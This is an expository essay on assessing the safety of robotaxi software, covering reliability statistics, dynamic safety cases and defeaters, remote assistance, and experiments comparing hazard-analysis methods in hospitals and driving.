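Engineers need to know what kinds of failure occurred as well as how many. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) investigates what happens when this detail is missing. The paper considers a safety monitor that checks each planned movement of the car and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when the movement was safe (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous one (a false negative).

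As in the earlier work, the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets a target of about one wrong decision in nine billion. Distinguishing the two types makes no difference until the monitor makes a mistake. After its first mistake, how many more correct decisions does the monitor need before the assessor regains 95% confidence in the same claim?

The number of further correct decisions needed to restore confidence after a mistake depends on what the assessor knows about the failure. In the paper's example, the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions before the mistake. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred needs roughly another ten billion. An assessor who knows which type of failure it was, and can show that neither type has a probability below 10^−15, needs about ten trillion. If the assessor can put a lower limit only on the total failure rate,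 confidence falls to zero and no number of correct decisions will restore it.

To see why the last result holds, suppose the failure was a false negative. An assessor with a limit only on the total probability of failure cannot rule out that a good monitor produces only false positives. If so, a good monitor could not have allowed the dangerous movement, so this one must be bad and its long clean record was luck. If each type of failure has a small minimum probability, a good monitor could have made the mistake, but a pessimistic assessor still considers that extremely unlikely.

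If 1,000 robotaxis ran day and night and each one's monitor made ten decisions a second, the fleet would make 900 billion decisions in about three years. Reaching ten trillion would take about 32 years, longer than any company would keep the same software.

Salako and Muhammad conclude that when the data don't record the type of failure, assessors can be dangerously optimistic even if they use a conservative method. As a partial remedy for old logs, they suggest calculating the confidence for every possible split between the types and using the lowest. A minimum for each type requires evidence that distinguishes the types, and they point to a large US field trial of vehicle warning systems in which analysts distinguished false alerts from missed ones. Oddly, then, evidence that such software makes both types of mistake helps an assessor recover confidence after a mistake.

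These are worst cases, and the targets are illustrative, not tied to any real vehicle's accident rate. A monitor that can never satisfy this assessor may still be good. But the finding matters for unforeseen hazards because they often first appear as a new type of failure. If the log records only "intervention failed", the company may mistake the first sign of a new hazard for another instance of an old one. The paper models two types of failure, and a real fleet has many more.

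### What the estimates assume

All these calculations extrapolate from past miles to future ones. Like the SPI thresholds calculated earlier, the simpler ones also treat each mile as independent of the last. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine what happens if failures can cluster, for example when a sudden change in driving conditions causes several mistakes in a row. At first, miles without a failure raise the assessor's confidence. But if the assessor has enough doubt about independence, a very long failure-free record can eventually lower that confidence, because a long stretch of easy conditions becomes a better explanation for the record than reliability.

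The test miles also have to resemble the miles in service. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) states that training data must be a random sample for the Good-Turing estimate to describe future cases. Test drives are rarely a random sample. A company may test its cars mostly on weekdays, on streets where its staff expect them to drive well, and with a safety driver who takes over before anything unusual develops. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers cannot convert results from one environment to another because they do not know how to measure how demanding each one is. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that only customers' own vehicles can supply representative data, and are working on a way to derive the frequencies of driving scenarios from that data. For a new robotaxi service, such data do not exist until after release.

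Surprises are also logged only if engineers recognise them. The robotaxi that rolls slowly over a fire hose records an uneventful trip. When a safety monitor brakes, it interrupts what the car had planned to do, so engineers have to use simulation to work out whether braking was necessary. A hazard that the car's sensors cannot register could occur a hundred times without adding to *N*₁.

The estimate also depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds. They could file the lorry with the stop signs, a stop sign on a T-shirt and a reflection of one in a shop window together under "misread sign", as one kind seen three times, or separately, as three kinds seen once each. With coarse enough categories, the log of Koopman's second system would look like that of the first, and the estimated share of new surprises would drop from 99% to almost nothing even though the car was the same. Engineers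 should therefore treat two surprises as the same kind only if one repair removes both. A company that wanted a good rating would be tempted to use broader categories, so an outside assessor should check the sorting.

The outside world changes while the fleet is driving. Good-Turing estimates cover only hazards that existed during the test but did not appear in it, so even a very long test cannot account for hazards that arrive later. For example, a billion miles driven before electric scooters became common contain no information about how the car reacts to them.

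Robotaxi companies break the assumption that the software stays the same more often than any other. The developer in Koopman's comparison fixes every surprise, but each fix changes the car, so strictly speaking, the billion miles were driven by earlier versions. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis drives 5 million miles a month and gets new software monthly. If only the latest version's miles count, a month without a death supports an upper bound of about 60 deaths per 100 million miles, some 55 times the rate for human drivers.

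Most updates change little, so discarding all earlier evidence would be too strict. Zhao and colleagues worked out in 2020 how much of that evidence an assessor can keep. The old version might, for instance, have driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to show that it was as safe as a human driver.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old | Further miles needed without a death |
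|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The same figures apply if the company keeps the software and moves to a new city. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from the start, because the assessor had a strong reason to trust the old version's design but has only a fairly weak belief that the new one is no worse. Past some point, a longer clean record for the old version even increases the distance required, because it suggests that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one may not match it.

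Even if a company's cars have improved steadily for years, a particular update may have made them worse. Zhao and colleagues fitted models to 51 months of disengagements, the occasions when control passed from Waymo's test cars to their human drivers. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests, but in their 2020 paper they warned against using them to judge safety. If the latest update made the car much worse, the forecast would not change until the next failure. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about repairs. They saw no upper limit to the harm a bad repair could do, and no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time.

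A company can at least find out whether its estimate was wrong. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the monitoring that ISO 21448 requires after release includes checking how accurate the estimate of the remaining risk was. Suppose a developer predicted at release that 1% of surprises would be of new kinds, but ten of the first 50 in service are. Chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference. Perhaps the test routes were too easy, engineers sorted the surprises too broadly, or an update introduced new faults. The count does not show which, so someone has to examine each of the ten surprises.

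## The argument for revising a safety case during operation

Even a long programme of test drives leaves a company unsure how dangerous its robotaxis are, and most of the missing data can only come from cars in service. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Michael Wagner, then chief executive of Edge Case Research, argue that a company can still release its cars responsibly if it keeps using field data to correct its mistakes.

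### Positive Trust Balance

A self-driving car has a "positive risk balance" if it is safer than a human driver. Koopman and Wagner accept some version of that goal and ask how a company can decide to release a car before it has the crash data to show that the car meets the goal.

1. A company should release a car only if it expects the car to be acceptably safe.
2. Practicable testing can support that expectation, but leaves a real chance that the car is much more dangerous than expected.
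3. Only operation on a large scale can remove most of this uncertainty.
4. A company that had to remove the uncertainty first could therefore never release the car.
5. If the company works hard to reduce the uncertainty after release, the risk over the car's lifetime may still be tolerable.
6. Release can therefore be responsible if the company combines practicable testing, rigorous engineering, field feedback and a strong safety culture.

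To support the claim about testing, they imagine a company that drives 10 million test miles, records 100 million miles of road data and simulates 10 billion miles from those recordings. An event that happens once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If it is absent, the simulation will include it only if somebody thinks to add it. A driving test would not show that the software is safe either. Examiners can pass a human after a brief drive because they also rely on a minimum age, supervised instruction and long experience of how people mature, and software has no equivalent.

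The argument depends mainly on what happens after release. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90% chance that its car causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it causes five. The expected rate is 0.95, slightly lower than the 1.09 for American drivers. If the true rate is five and nobody notices for a billion miles, the cars kill 50 people, whereas human drivers would have killed about 11. If the company notices after 20 million miles and withdraws the fleet, the cars kill about one.

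A single death in 20 million miles would be weak evidence, so the company needs another way to tell that its car is unsafe. If there are 100 near misses for every death, the bad car will have about 100 near misses in that distance and the good one about ten. Koopman and Wagner's condition is that near misses must be much more common than losses. Staff must also report near misses even when doing so could delay expansion, which is one reason for including safety culture.

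### Dynamic safety cases and defeaters

The duty to revise safety cases predates robotaxis. British railway regulations from 1994, quoted in Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, required operators to revise their safety cases "whenever it is appropriate". Kelly and McDermid considered revision almost inevitable because a safety case written before operation relies on predictions.

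*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed making revision a routine part of operation. *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a talk by Habli based on that paper, describes a four-step cycle in which engineers identify what they are unsure of in the safety case, monitor related quantities, analyse whether their confidence should change, and respond. Some responses can follow rules written in advance. If a robotaxi's safety case assumes light traffic and traffic becomes heavy, a rule can remove every branch of the argument that depends on that assumption. Another can give an engineer an urgent task when confidence in a claim falls below a set level.

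*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that a safety argument should not change often, and that having to update it after operation means it was invalid to begin with. This is correct for a hazard that existed at release, because the safety claim was already false. But a company that treats each revision as an admission of fault has a reason to delay revisions.

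Later methods update the safety case quantitatively. Denney and Pai developed theirs to detect "practical drift", in which staff relax safeguards to improve service and no accidents follow. In their taxiing example, relaxing the first safeguard raised the risk but left it in the category "low", so a manager who looked only at categories would have missed the increase. The method does not yet cover replacing a safeguard. It updates the numbers in an argument but not the argument's structure, and an unforeseen hazard often needs a new branch, which an engineer has to write.

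Engineers can also record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. Suppose a company claims that its software detects pedestrians and cites a test. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false, such as that the software might miss a person who is crawling. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as that the test cameras may have been cleaner than those in service. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence, even if sound, does not establish the claim, such as that everyone in the test was an adult.

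*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters as systematically as for hazards, and even writing a countercase, which argues that the product is unsafe. The aim is to offset confirmation bias, the tendency of people building a safety case to read information in its favour. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard record for each doubt. It covers who raised the doubt, what prompted it, where it applies, how the team resolved it, what risk remains and when to review it. Rejected doubts also stay on file, which is useful if field data later show that they were justified. So far, the cards have been applied in two case studies, but there has been no user study.

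*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) turns Positive Trust Balance into a template. A company uses its three branches to argue that it is trustworthy ("Live It Right"), that its design is safe ("Engineer It Right") and that it deals with hazards uncovered in service ("Operate It Right"). Engineers estimate how often each cause of a hazard should occur and compare the estimates with field data. Wagner and Carlan also invite anyone to send them defeaters, so in principle a firefighter could challenge the template.

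They acknowledge that defining SPIs and automating the analysis of changes is time-consuming, and that companies still need a way to weigh service against safety after a violation. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) reports assessing several developers' safety cases with a method that draws on the template. But *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, found that practical applications of dynamic safety cases are still scarce.

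Researchers have proposed similar methods for general-purpose AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) left open when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers a pattern for models that keep changing, with SPIs linked to claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends specifying in advance what triggers a new evaluation and when the case no longer holds. Practice is less specific than these proposals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as saying it may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

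### A revision for people in yellow clothing

Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Koopman's team found the problem and concluded that the system had apparently not been trained on rain or roadworks. Software with such a gap may treat anything yellow as a road sign. The safety case and figures below are invented, and the revision follows the five steps that Kelly and McDermid recommend.

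Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its software misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. In a test on recordings of 50,000 people, the software missed 25. None of the 50,000 wore bright yellow, but 1% of pedestrians in the city do, and the software mistakes half of them for signs. The true rate in the city is therefore about 5.5 misses per 1,000, more than five times the claimed limit.

A road worker in a yellow jacket steps off the kerb, and a car brakes late. According to the log, the software had labelled the worker as a sign. Engineers search the fleet's recordings and find 40 similar cases.

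The engineers then locate the problem in the argument. The test result is still true, but the safety case relied on the assumption that the recordings showed the clothing people wear in the ODD. Nobody had written this down because nobody had thought about clothing. The engineers add the assumption and mark it as false, which makes it an undercutting defeater.

The detection claim no longer holds, so the claim above it, that the car does not hit pedestrians, loses support. Claims about cyclists and about predicting movement are also in doubt if they rely on the same recordings. Kelly and McDermid advise marking everything that might be affected, then clearing items one by one and recording why. The braking-distance tests can be cleared at once because they did not involve recognising people. The lidar evidence is still partly valid. Lidar detects a solid object whatever its colour, so the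 car will still stop for a worker standing in its lane. But if the car mistakes a worker for a sign, it expects the worker to stay still, so lidar does not help when the worker is about to step off the kerb.

To remedy the problem, the company could weaken the requirement, narrow the operating conditions or find new evidence. It cannot defend a weaker requirement, so it keeps the cars away from roadworks and out of the rain, slows them near any yellow object as tall as a person, and retrains the software. Each remedy can damage another part of the safety case. For example, slowing down for real signs may cause rear-end collisions, and the retrained software may miss people whom the old version detected.

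**Rebuild the argument.** Engineers start from the highest claim that fell and work down to the evidence.

| Part of the safety case | At release | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Detection claim | Fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 missed | The same limit, overall and for people in yellow |
| Assumption | None recorded | The recordings cover the clothing, weather and roadworks in the ODD |
| Evidence | 25 misses among 50,000 people | The old test repeated with the new software, plus 3,000 people in yellow without a miss |
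| Operation | All streets in the ODD | No roadworks or rain, and lower speed near yellow objects, until the evidence is complete |
| Indicators | Late braking for pedestrians | Late braking, plus objects labelled as signs that later move |

By the 3/*n* rule, detecting 3,000 people in yellow without a miss would support the limit with 95% confidence. The new indicator may be more valuable than the new test. Few real signs move, and a car can count the moving objects it classifies as signs without knowing what they are. The count would also reveal when the software mistakes a person in a red coat for a stop sign, even if nobody at the company had thought of red coats.

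Because the software has changed, the company has to redo the safety argument for detection for everyone, and for any function that uses the detection output. While the old software is still running under the narrower conditions, some of its record remains useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example of a move to conditions with fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in the safety claim is 84% with no earlier evidence and about 90% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions. Old scenarios beyond the first 1,000 add little confidence.

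A narrow repair would leave similar gaps. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) give the hypothetical example of software that has learned, from a coincidence in its training data, that shirt colour predicts whether someone will step into the street. Test planners would not vary shirt colour because they would see no reason for it to matter. Retraining may also fail, as robotaxi companies have found, so the restrictions should stay until the new evidence is available.

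### Objections and replies

Pedestrians bear part of the risk while the company learns, though they never agreed to it. Supporters of Positive Trust Balance can reply that the company must expect acceptable safety before release, and that delay also leads to deaths if the cars would have been safer than human drivers. A company can also start with a small deployment. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which the size of each stage depends on a cautious estimate of how long the fleet will run without a failure. This limits the total harm but does not control who suffers it. In the yellow-clothing example, pedestrians as a whole might be safer than before while road workers were in more danger. Koopman and Wagner therefore want risk targets to consider any increased risk to vulnerable road users.

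Feedback may also come too late. The main answer is to learn from near misses, and Habli adds that accidents are rarely total surprises, because the information usually exists but is hard to find, complicated to analyse or given low priority. That is a good reason to look harder, but the one report that mattered is easier to pick out after an accident than beforehand, among thousands of others. Koopman writes in the 2026 essay that "Getting lucky doesn't scale" and advises fixing a problem the first time it appears, whether or not anyone was hurt.

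A company's promise to repair the car later can become an excuse for weak work before release. Koopman and Wagner anticipated this and ruled out setting low initial goals on the grounds that updates will fix the bugs. Wagner and Carlan's template requires the company to argue that it has not done this, and uses SPIs to track departures from the company's own safety policies. At release, though, an assessor can examine the testing but not the future repairs. Their answer to this problem is much stronger if someone outside the company can enforce the promise, for example by issuing a permit that lapses when the company stops investigating incidents.

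Finally, if the risk has a heavy tail, new kinds of surprise may keep coming however fast engineers fix the old ones. Koopman, who has argued for field feedback for years, largely accepts this. In the essay, Koopman says companies need only catch enough unusual situations to make the remaining risk tolerable, but thinks even that is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. Until then, Koopman thinks people will have to handle the situations the software was not trained for.

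### Remote assistants

A remote assistant is a person who helps a robotaxi from a distance, for instance by checking its camera images to decide whether a traffic light is red. Koopman considers robotaxis not viable for general use without this help, and sets four conditions for the help to be safe.

The hardest condition to meet is that the car must detect when it needs help, because machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. In the yellow-clothing example, the software mistakenly detects a sign with high confidence, so the car never requests help and even an excellent assistant could not provide it.

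The assistant also has to understand the situation, which may mean reviewing what happened before the call. A person lying on the road may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.

Assistance requires enough time and control to solve the problem. Understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers almost 280 metres in 20 seconds, so assistance works best when the car can wait safely. It also depends on staffing. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and 1,000 cars ask for help at once, 20 assistants who need a minute per car will take 50 minutes to reach the last one.

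The last condition is that the company must keep the assistants' own mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring. The industry disagrees with Koopman about how much depends on the assistants. Yoshida reports in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question* that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that remote staff give the car "an input" while the car stays in charge of driving. The newsletter Changing Lanes also explains that Waymo's software evaluates the advice before acting on it. But a car that asks about a traffic light because it cannot tell the colour has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, cites an incident triggered by a remote assistant in which a robotaxi passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026.

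The safety case should therefore cover remote assistance, with its own claims and SPIs. A company could measure how long cars wait for a response and how many responses are wrong. It could also review a sample of recordings to estimate how often a car should have requested help but did not.

### Hazards that have not yet appeared

A company can correct a hazard before its own cars encounter it if another fleet reports it, or if a broad repair happens to cover it, as the count of moving signs covers red coats. It can also act after a near miss, before anyone is injured. But if a hazard has left no trace anywhere and nobody has imagined it, the company has no reason to revise the safety case to address it. Until the first trace appears, constantly revising the safety case gives no more warning of that hazard than leaving it unchanged after release.

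How much revision can achieve after that depends on whether the harm occurs gradually or all at once. Suppose a hazard would kill 20 people over ten years, one at a time. If the company finds and removes the cause after the second death, it saves 18 lives. If the same 20 people would die in a single event, such as a tunnel fire in which stopped robotaxis block the way out, revision saves none of them and can only prevent a repetition. Positive Trust Balance assumes that a company can learn from small losses and near misses before it suffers large ones. That assumption fails when a severe event has no precursors.

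Companies have to put protection against such events in place beforehand. A company can limit how many of its cars enter a tunnel at once and give firefighters a way to move them. Koopman likewise urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet been through. These measures do not require anyone to predict exactly what will go wrong, but a company has to decide to pay for them before it has field data to justify the cost.

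## Experiments on finding hazards before deployment

Most safety work starts from a list of hazards, although some measures, such as a limit on the number of cars in a tunnel, can protect people from hazards that nobody has named. Researchers have measured how many hazards teams find and miss when they draw up such lists. Few of these experiments involve self-driving cars. The most useful figures come from hospitals, where staff repeat the same procedures many times and report what goes wrong.

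### Comparisons of analysis methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part, or a procedure step by step, and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method, they model the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then identify when a command would be dangerous, even if nothing has broken. For a robotaxi, FMEA might begin with a faulty lidar, a fault tree with an injured pedestrian, and STPA with a command to accelerate at the wrong moment.

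Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared the three methods with three groups of seven students. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft's collision warnings). The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours per task to list safety requirements for the software.

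| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but also took the longest. Per hour of work, it produced only slightly more than FMEA (23% of the requirements against 21%). The ranking is tentative because there were only three group results for each method and the students had little experience of safety analysis.

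The paper calls the first column "recall", which normally means the share of everything there was to find. Here the total is only what the three methods produced between them, so the experiment doesn't show how many requirements all three missed. The three shares also add up to 100%, which is possible only if no requirement appeared on two lists or if the calculation counted duplicates twice.

STPA also relies on foresight. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* that analysts have to write down the hazards before they begin, and that the method does little to help find them. In their analysis of a driverless car, the hazard was coming too close to pedestrians. They named two behaviours that could cause it: failing to stop for someone in the car's lane, and leaving the lane towards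 someone nearby. They then derived 14 unsafe commands from these behaviours. They warn that analysts who forget a dangerous behaviour will also miss the scenarios that follow from it. Neither of the two behaviours covers a car that rolls backwards into a passenger who has just got out.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two teams of five in a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One team spent two hours on a structured "what if" discussion and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours, including lunch, on a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72.

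Only 17 of the first team's 61 risks fully matched risks on the second team's list, and another 11 partially matched. The first team fully identified none of the 12 risks that the second team gave its highest priority, and it missed seven of them entirely, including the risk of recording the wrong dose.

Both the people and the methods differed, so the experiment cannot show which caused the low overlap. But Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process and also identified few of the same risks. The choice of people evidently matters, even when the method is the same.

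### Hazard analyses checked against incidents

A harder test is to compare an analysis with what actually went wrong. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, did this for two hospital teams that had applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, did it for lung radiotherapy and cite a similar check by Yang and colleagues. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) is the largest check and covers 15 months of incident reports at a German hospital.

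| Study | Treatment | Incidents compared | Incidents of a kind on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Two antibiotics | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Precisely targeted radiotherapy | 33 | 20 (61%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Lung radiotherapy | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Kornek and colleagues | External beam radiotherapy | 133 | 91 (68%) |

The shares are surprisingly similar, but they do not all measure foresight. The antibiotic incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009, and the teams met in 2009, so they could have remembered the incidents, but they still left out 41% of them. In the German study, the list of 23 possible failures existed before the reports came in, so its 68% is a better measure of prediction.

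Even that figure depends heavily on one common mistake. Errors in outlining or labelling organs that the radiation should spare accounted for 68 reports, and the list had covered only about 35% of the remaining 65. A short list that includes the most frequent failure can match most incidents and still miss many of the rarer kinds.

Many of the missed hazards were omissions, delays or scheduling problems. Seven of the nine unlisted antibiotic incidents were omitted doses. In lung radiotherapy, most were delays or problems with appointment times, and two were failures to take a scheduled image. Gilmore and Rowbottom report that their team had talked mainly about people doing something wrong and less about people not doing something. A robotaxi team could similarly list every way the car might steer badly but overlook the hazards it creates by standing still.

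None of the lung radiotherapy incidents harmed a patient, and those that the team had missed were mostly minor, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. At the German hospital, however, the 42 unmatched reports added 16 failures to the list, and staff gave these about the same risk scores as the original 23. In the highest-scoring of the 16, an administrator mistypes a returning patient's details, fails to find the old record and creates a second one. A doctor might then plan treatment without knowing how much radiation the patient had already received.

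These checks can also make an analysis look worse than it was. If a team identifies a hazard and removes it, no incident follows, so the success does not appear in the comparison. At the German hospital, nobody reported 12 of the original 23 failures. Some may have been rare, some may have happened without anyone reporting them, and the hospital's precautions may have prevented others.

Such checks seem to be rare outside hospitals, and the existing ones are often old. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, examined how complete a risk analysis turned out to be as a chemical plant was built and operated. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, used investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board to show how analysts had missed or underestimated hazards. Accident investigations alone cannot show what share of hazards analysts had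 foreseen, because they leave out the plants where the analysis worked.

### Automated search in driving data and simulation

A robotaxi company records far more driving than its engineers can watch, so software has to select the scenes worth examining. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, tried this approach with lidar data, mostly from European motorways. Two experts first drew a network of reasons why the lidar software might miss an object, such as another object hiding it or wet roads causing reflections.

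The researchers used 80% of the data to calculate how often the software missed objects under each combination of conditions. In the other 20%, they looked for scenes with an unusual number of results to which the network assigned a low probability, such as a missed car in plain view. Such a scene may involve a triggering condition that the experts had left out.

The method flagged about 3.7% of the test scenes. The experts examined 62 scenes flagged for missed objects and could suggest a new condition for 33 of them. Their ten suggestions included dense traffic, vehicle size, roadworks and cars loaded on a trailer. Another was labelling errors in the data, which are not a driving hazard.

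The team then added three of the suggestions to the network, one at a time, to see whether fewer scenes remained surprising.

| Suggested condition | Change in surprising scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | 25% fewer | Accepted |
| Motorway or town | 4% fewer | More data needed, since over 99% came from motorways |
| Whether the other vehicle was parked, stopped or moving | 29% more | Rejected |

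The search is useful because it gives experts a reason to look at scenes they would otherwise skip, but people still have to recognise what is unusual. The software can count an object as missed only if somebody labelled it. The data had no label for the cars on a trailer, which resemble the lorry loaded with stop signs, so they remained untested. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the network might remain incomplete even after many rounds.

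Simulation can also produce scenes that no test car has encountered. Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed existing techniques and found that they did not meet the requirements of ISO 21448. They also checked the generated scenarios for omissions, and no automated approach covered everything that a real operational design domain (ODD) might contain. The missing items included gravel, yellow lane markings, a faulty bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. The reviewers thought of these examples themselves, so their list is also limited by what experts know, and no practical test can prove that a generator is complete.

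The review also describes a trade-off between two kinds of search. Optimisation repeatedly changes a scenario to make the car perform worse, so it is good at finding danger but can keep finding variations of one problem. Systematically combining road layouts, vehicles and weather covers a wider range of scenarios but does not target dangerous ones. The review recommends using both. Temporary changes such as roadworks received less attention than other parts of the scene.

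Language models can also extend a list of hazards, suggesting hundreds in minutes. Some suggestions that aren't on an expert's list will be nonsense, but one may be a real hazard that the expert missed, and automatic scoring against the list would count both as errors. Accident reports are a better standard only if the accidents happened after the model was trained. Otherwise, the model may be repeating a report from its training data.

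### Warnings about unreliable perception

If a search before release misses a hazard, a car might still detect in service that something is wrong. A novelty detector compares each new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the input looks unfamiliar. A related monitor uses current conditions to predict whether the perception software is likely to make a mistake.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested five monitors of the second type on driving images. Four used the weather, the kind of street, the time of day and measures of image quality to predict whether a standard object detector would miss something. The fifth made random predictions. The table gives the results for hazardous misses, those in the area where an overlooked car could lead to a collision, converted to rates per 10,000 images.

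| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses not caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 48 | 9 | 7,686 |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 22 | 35 | 3,906 |
| Random guessing | 15 | 23 | 4,311 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 38 | 3,956 |
| Fuzzy rules, the paper's own method | 0 | 50 | 320 |

The neural network caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it raised a false alarm on more than three quarters of all images, so a robotaxi that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. The paper's own monitor rarely interrupted the car, but it caught no hazardous misses and therefore added no protection. The paper emphasises the few interruptions and argues that the chosen operating conditions left little room for improvement. The test set had only about 2,300 images and about ten hazardous misses, so the exact rates are uncertain.

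These monitors can react only to the conditions they measure, such as weather and image quality, so they would miss a person in bright yellow on a clear day. A true novelty detector might notice the clothing, but to test it, experimenters have to choose inputs they consider unfamiliar, for example by training it on summer drives and testing it on snow. Success with snow would not show that the detector can flag a person walking backwards with a sofa, where every object is familiar and only the combination is new.

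False alarms are a problem even for a good detector, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary scenes. In a million scenes, it would catch 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Engineers could review these alarms later to find new hazards, but a car could not brake hard for each one.

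### Estimating what two teams both missed

All these experiments need a standard to score against, which may be a pooled list, a set of incident reports or a collection of labelled objects. A hazard missing from the standard counts as neither found nor missed, so no experiment can directly measure what share of the unforeseen hazards a search finds. However, the overlap between two independent lists can indicate how many hazards are on neither.

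Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For a robotaxi, suppose team A lists 40 hazards, team B lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all hazards, its own 30 imply a total of about 100:

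*N* ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m* = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

Together the teams found 58 different hazards out of an estimated total of about 100, so about 42 are missing. If their lists had shared 24 hazards, the estimated total would be 50, and the teams would have found 46 of them. Like the Good-Turing estimate, this calculation uses repetition to estimate what nobody has seen, but it needs only two lists and no driving.

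Potts and colleagues applied a version that corrects for small numbers to the warfarin service. Counting each partial match as half a match, they estimated 190 risks in total. The two teams had found about 110 of these, which leaves about 80 that neither found. The estimate depends on what counts as the same risk. It falls to about 150 if partial matches count as full matches, and rises to about 260 if they don't count as matches. When two researchers first compared the lists separately, they agreed only moderately about which risks matched.

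The method also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a robotaxi has 200 hazards, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 50 obvious ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the 150 obscure ones. On average, each team would list about 48 hazards, and about 32 would be on both lists. The formula would then give a total of about 70 instead of 200. Most of the overlap comes from the obvious hazards, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

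Teams can also miss the same hazards. Neither team at the warfarin service mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood samples. Both lists also largely omitted the serious problems in communication with family doctors that earlier investigations had found. Both teams had worked from the same task diagram, which covered only what the service itself controlled. Shared omissions make the estimate too low. It can also be too high if the teams deliberately search in different places, for instance if one studies sensors and the other passengers.

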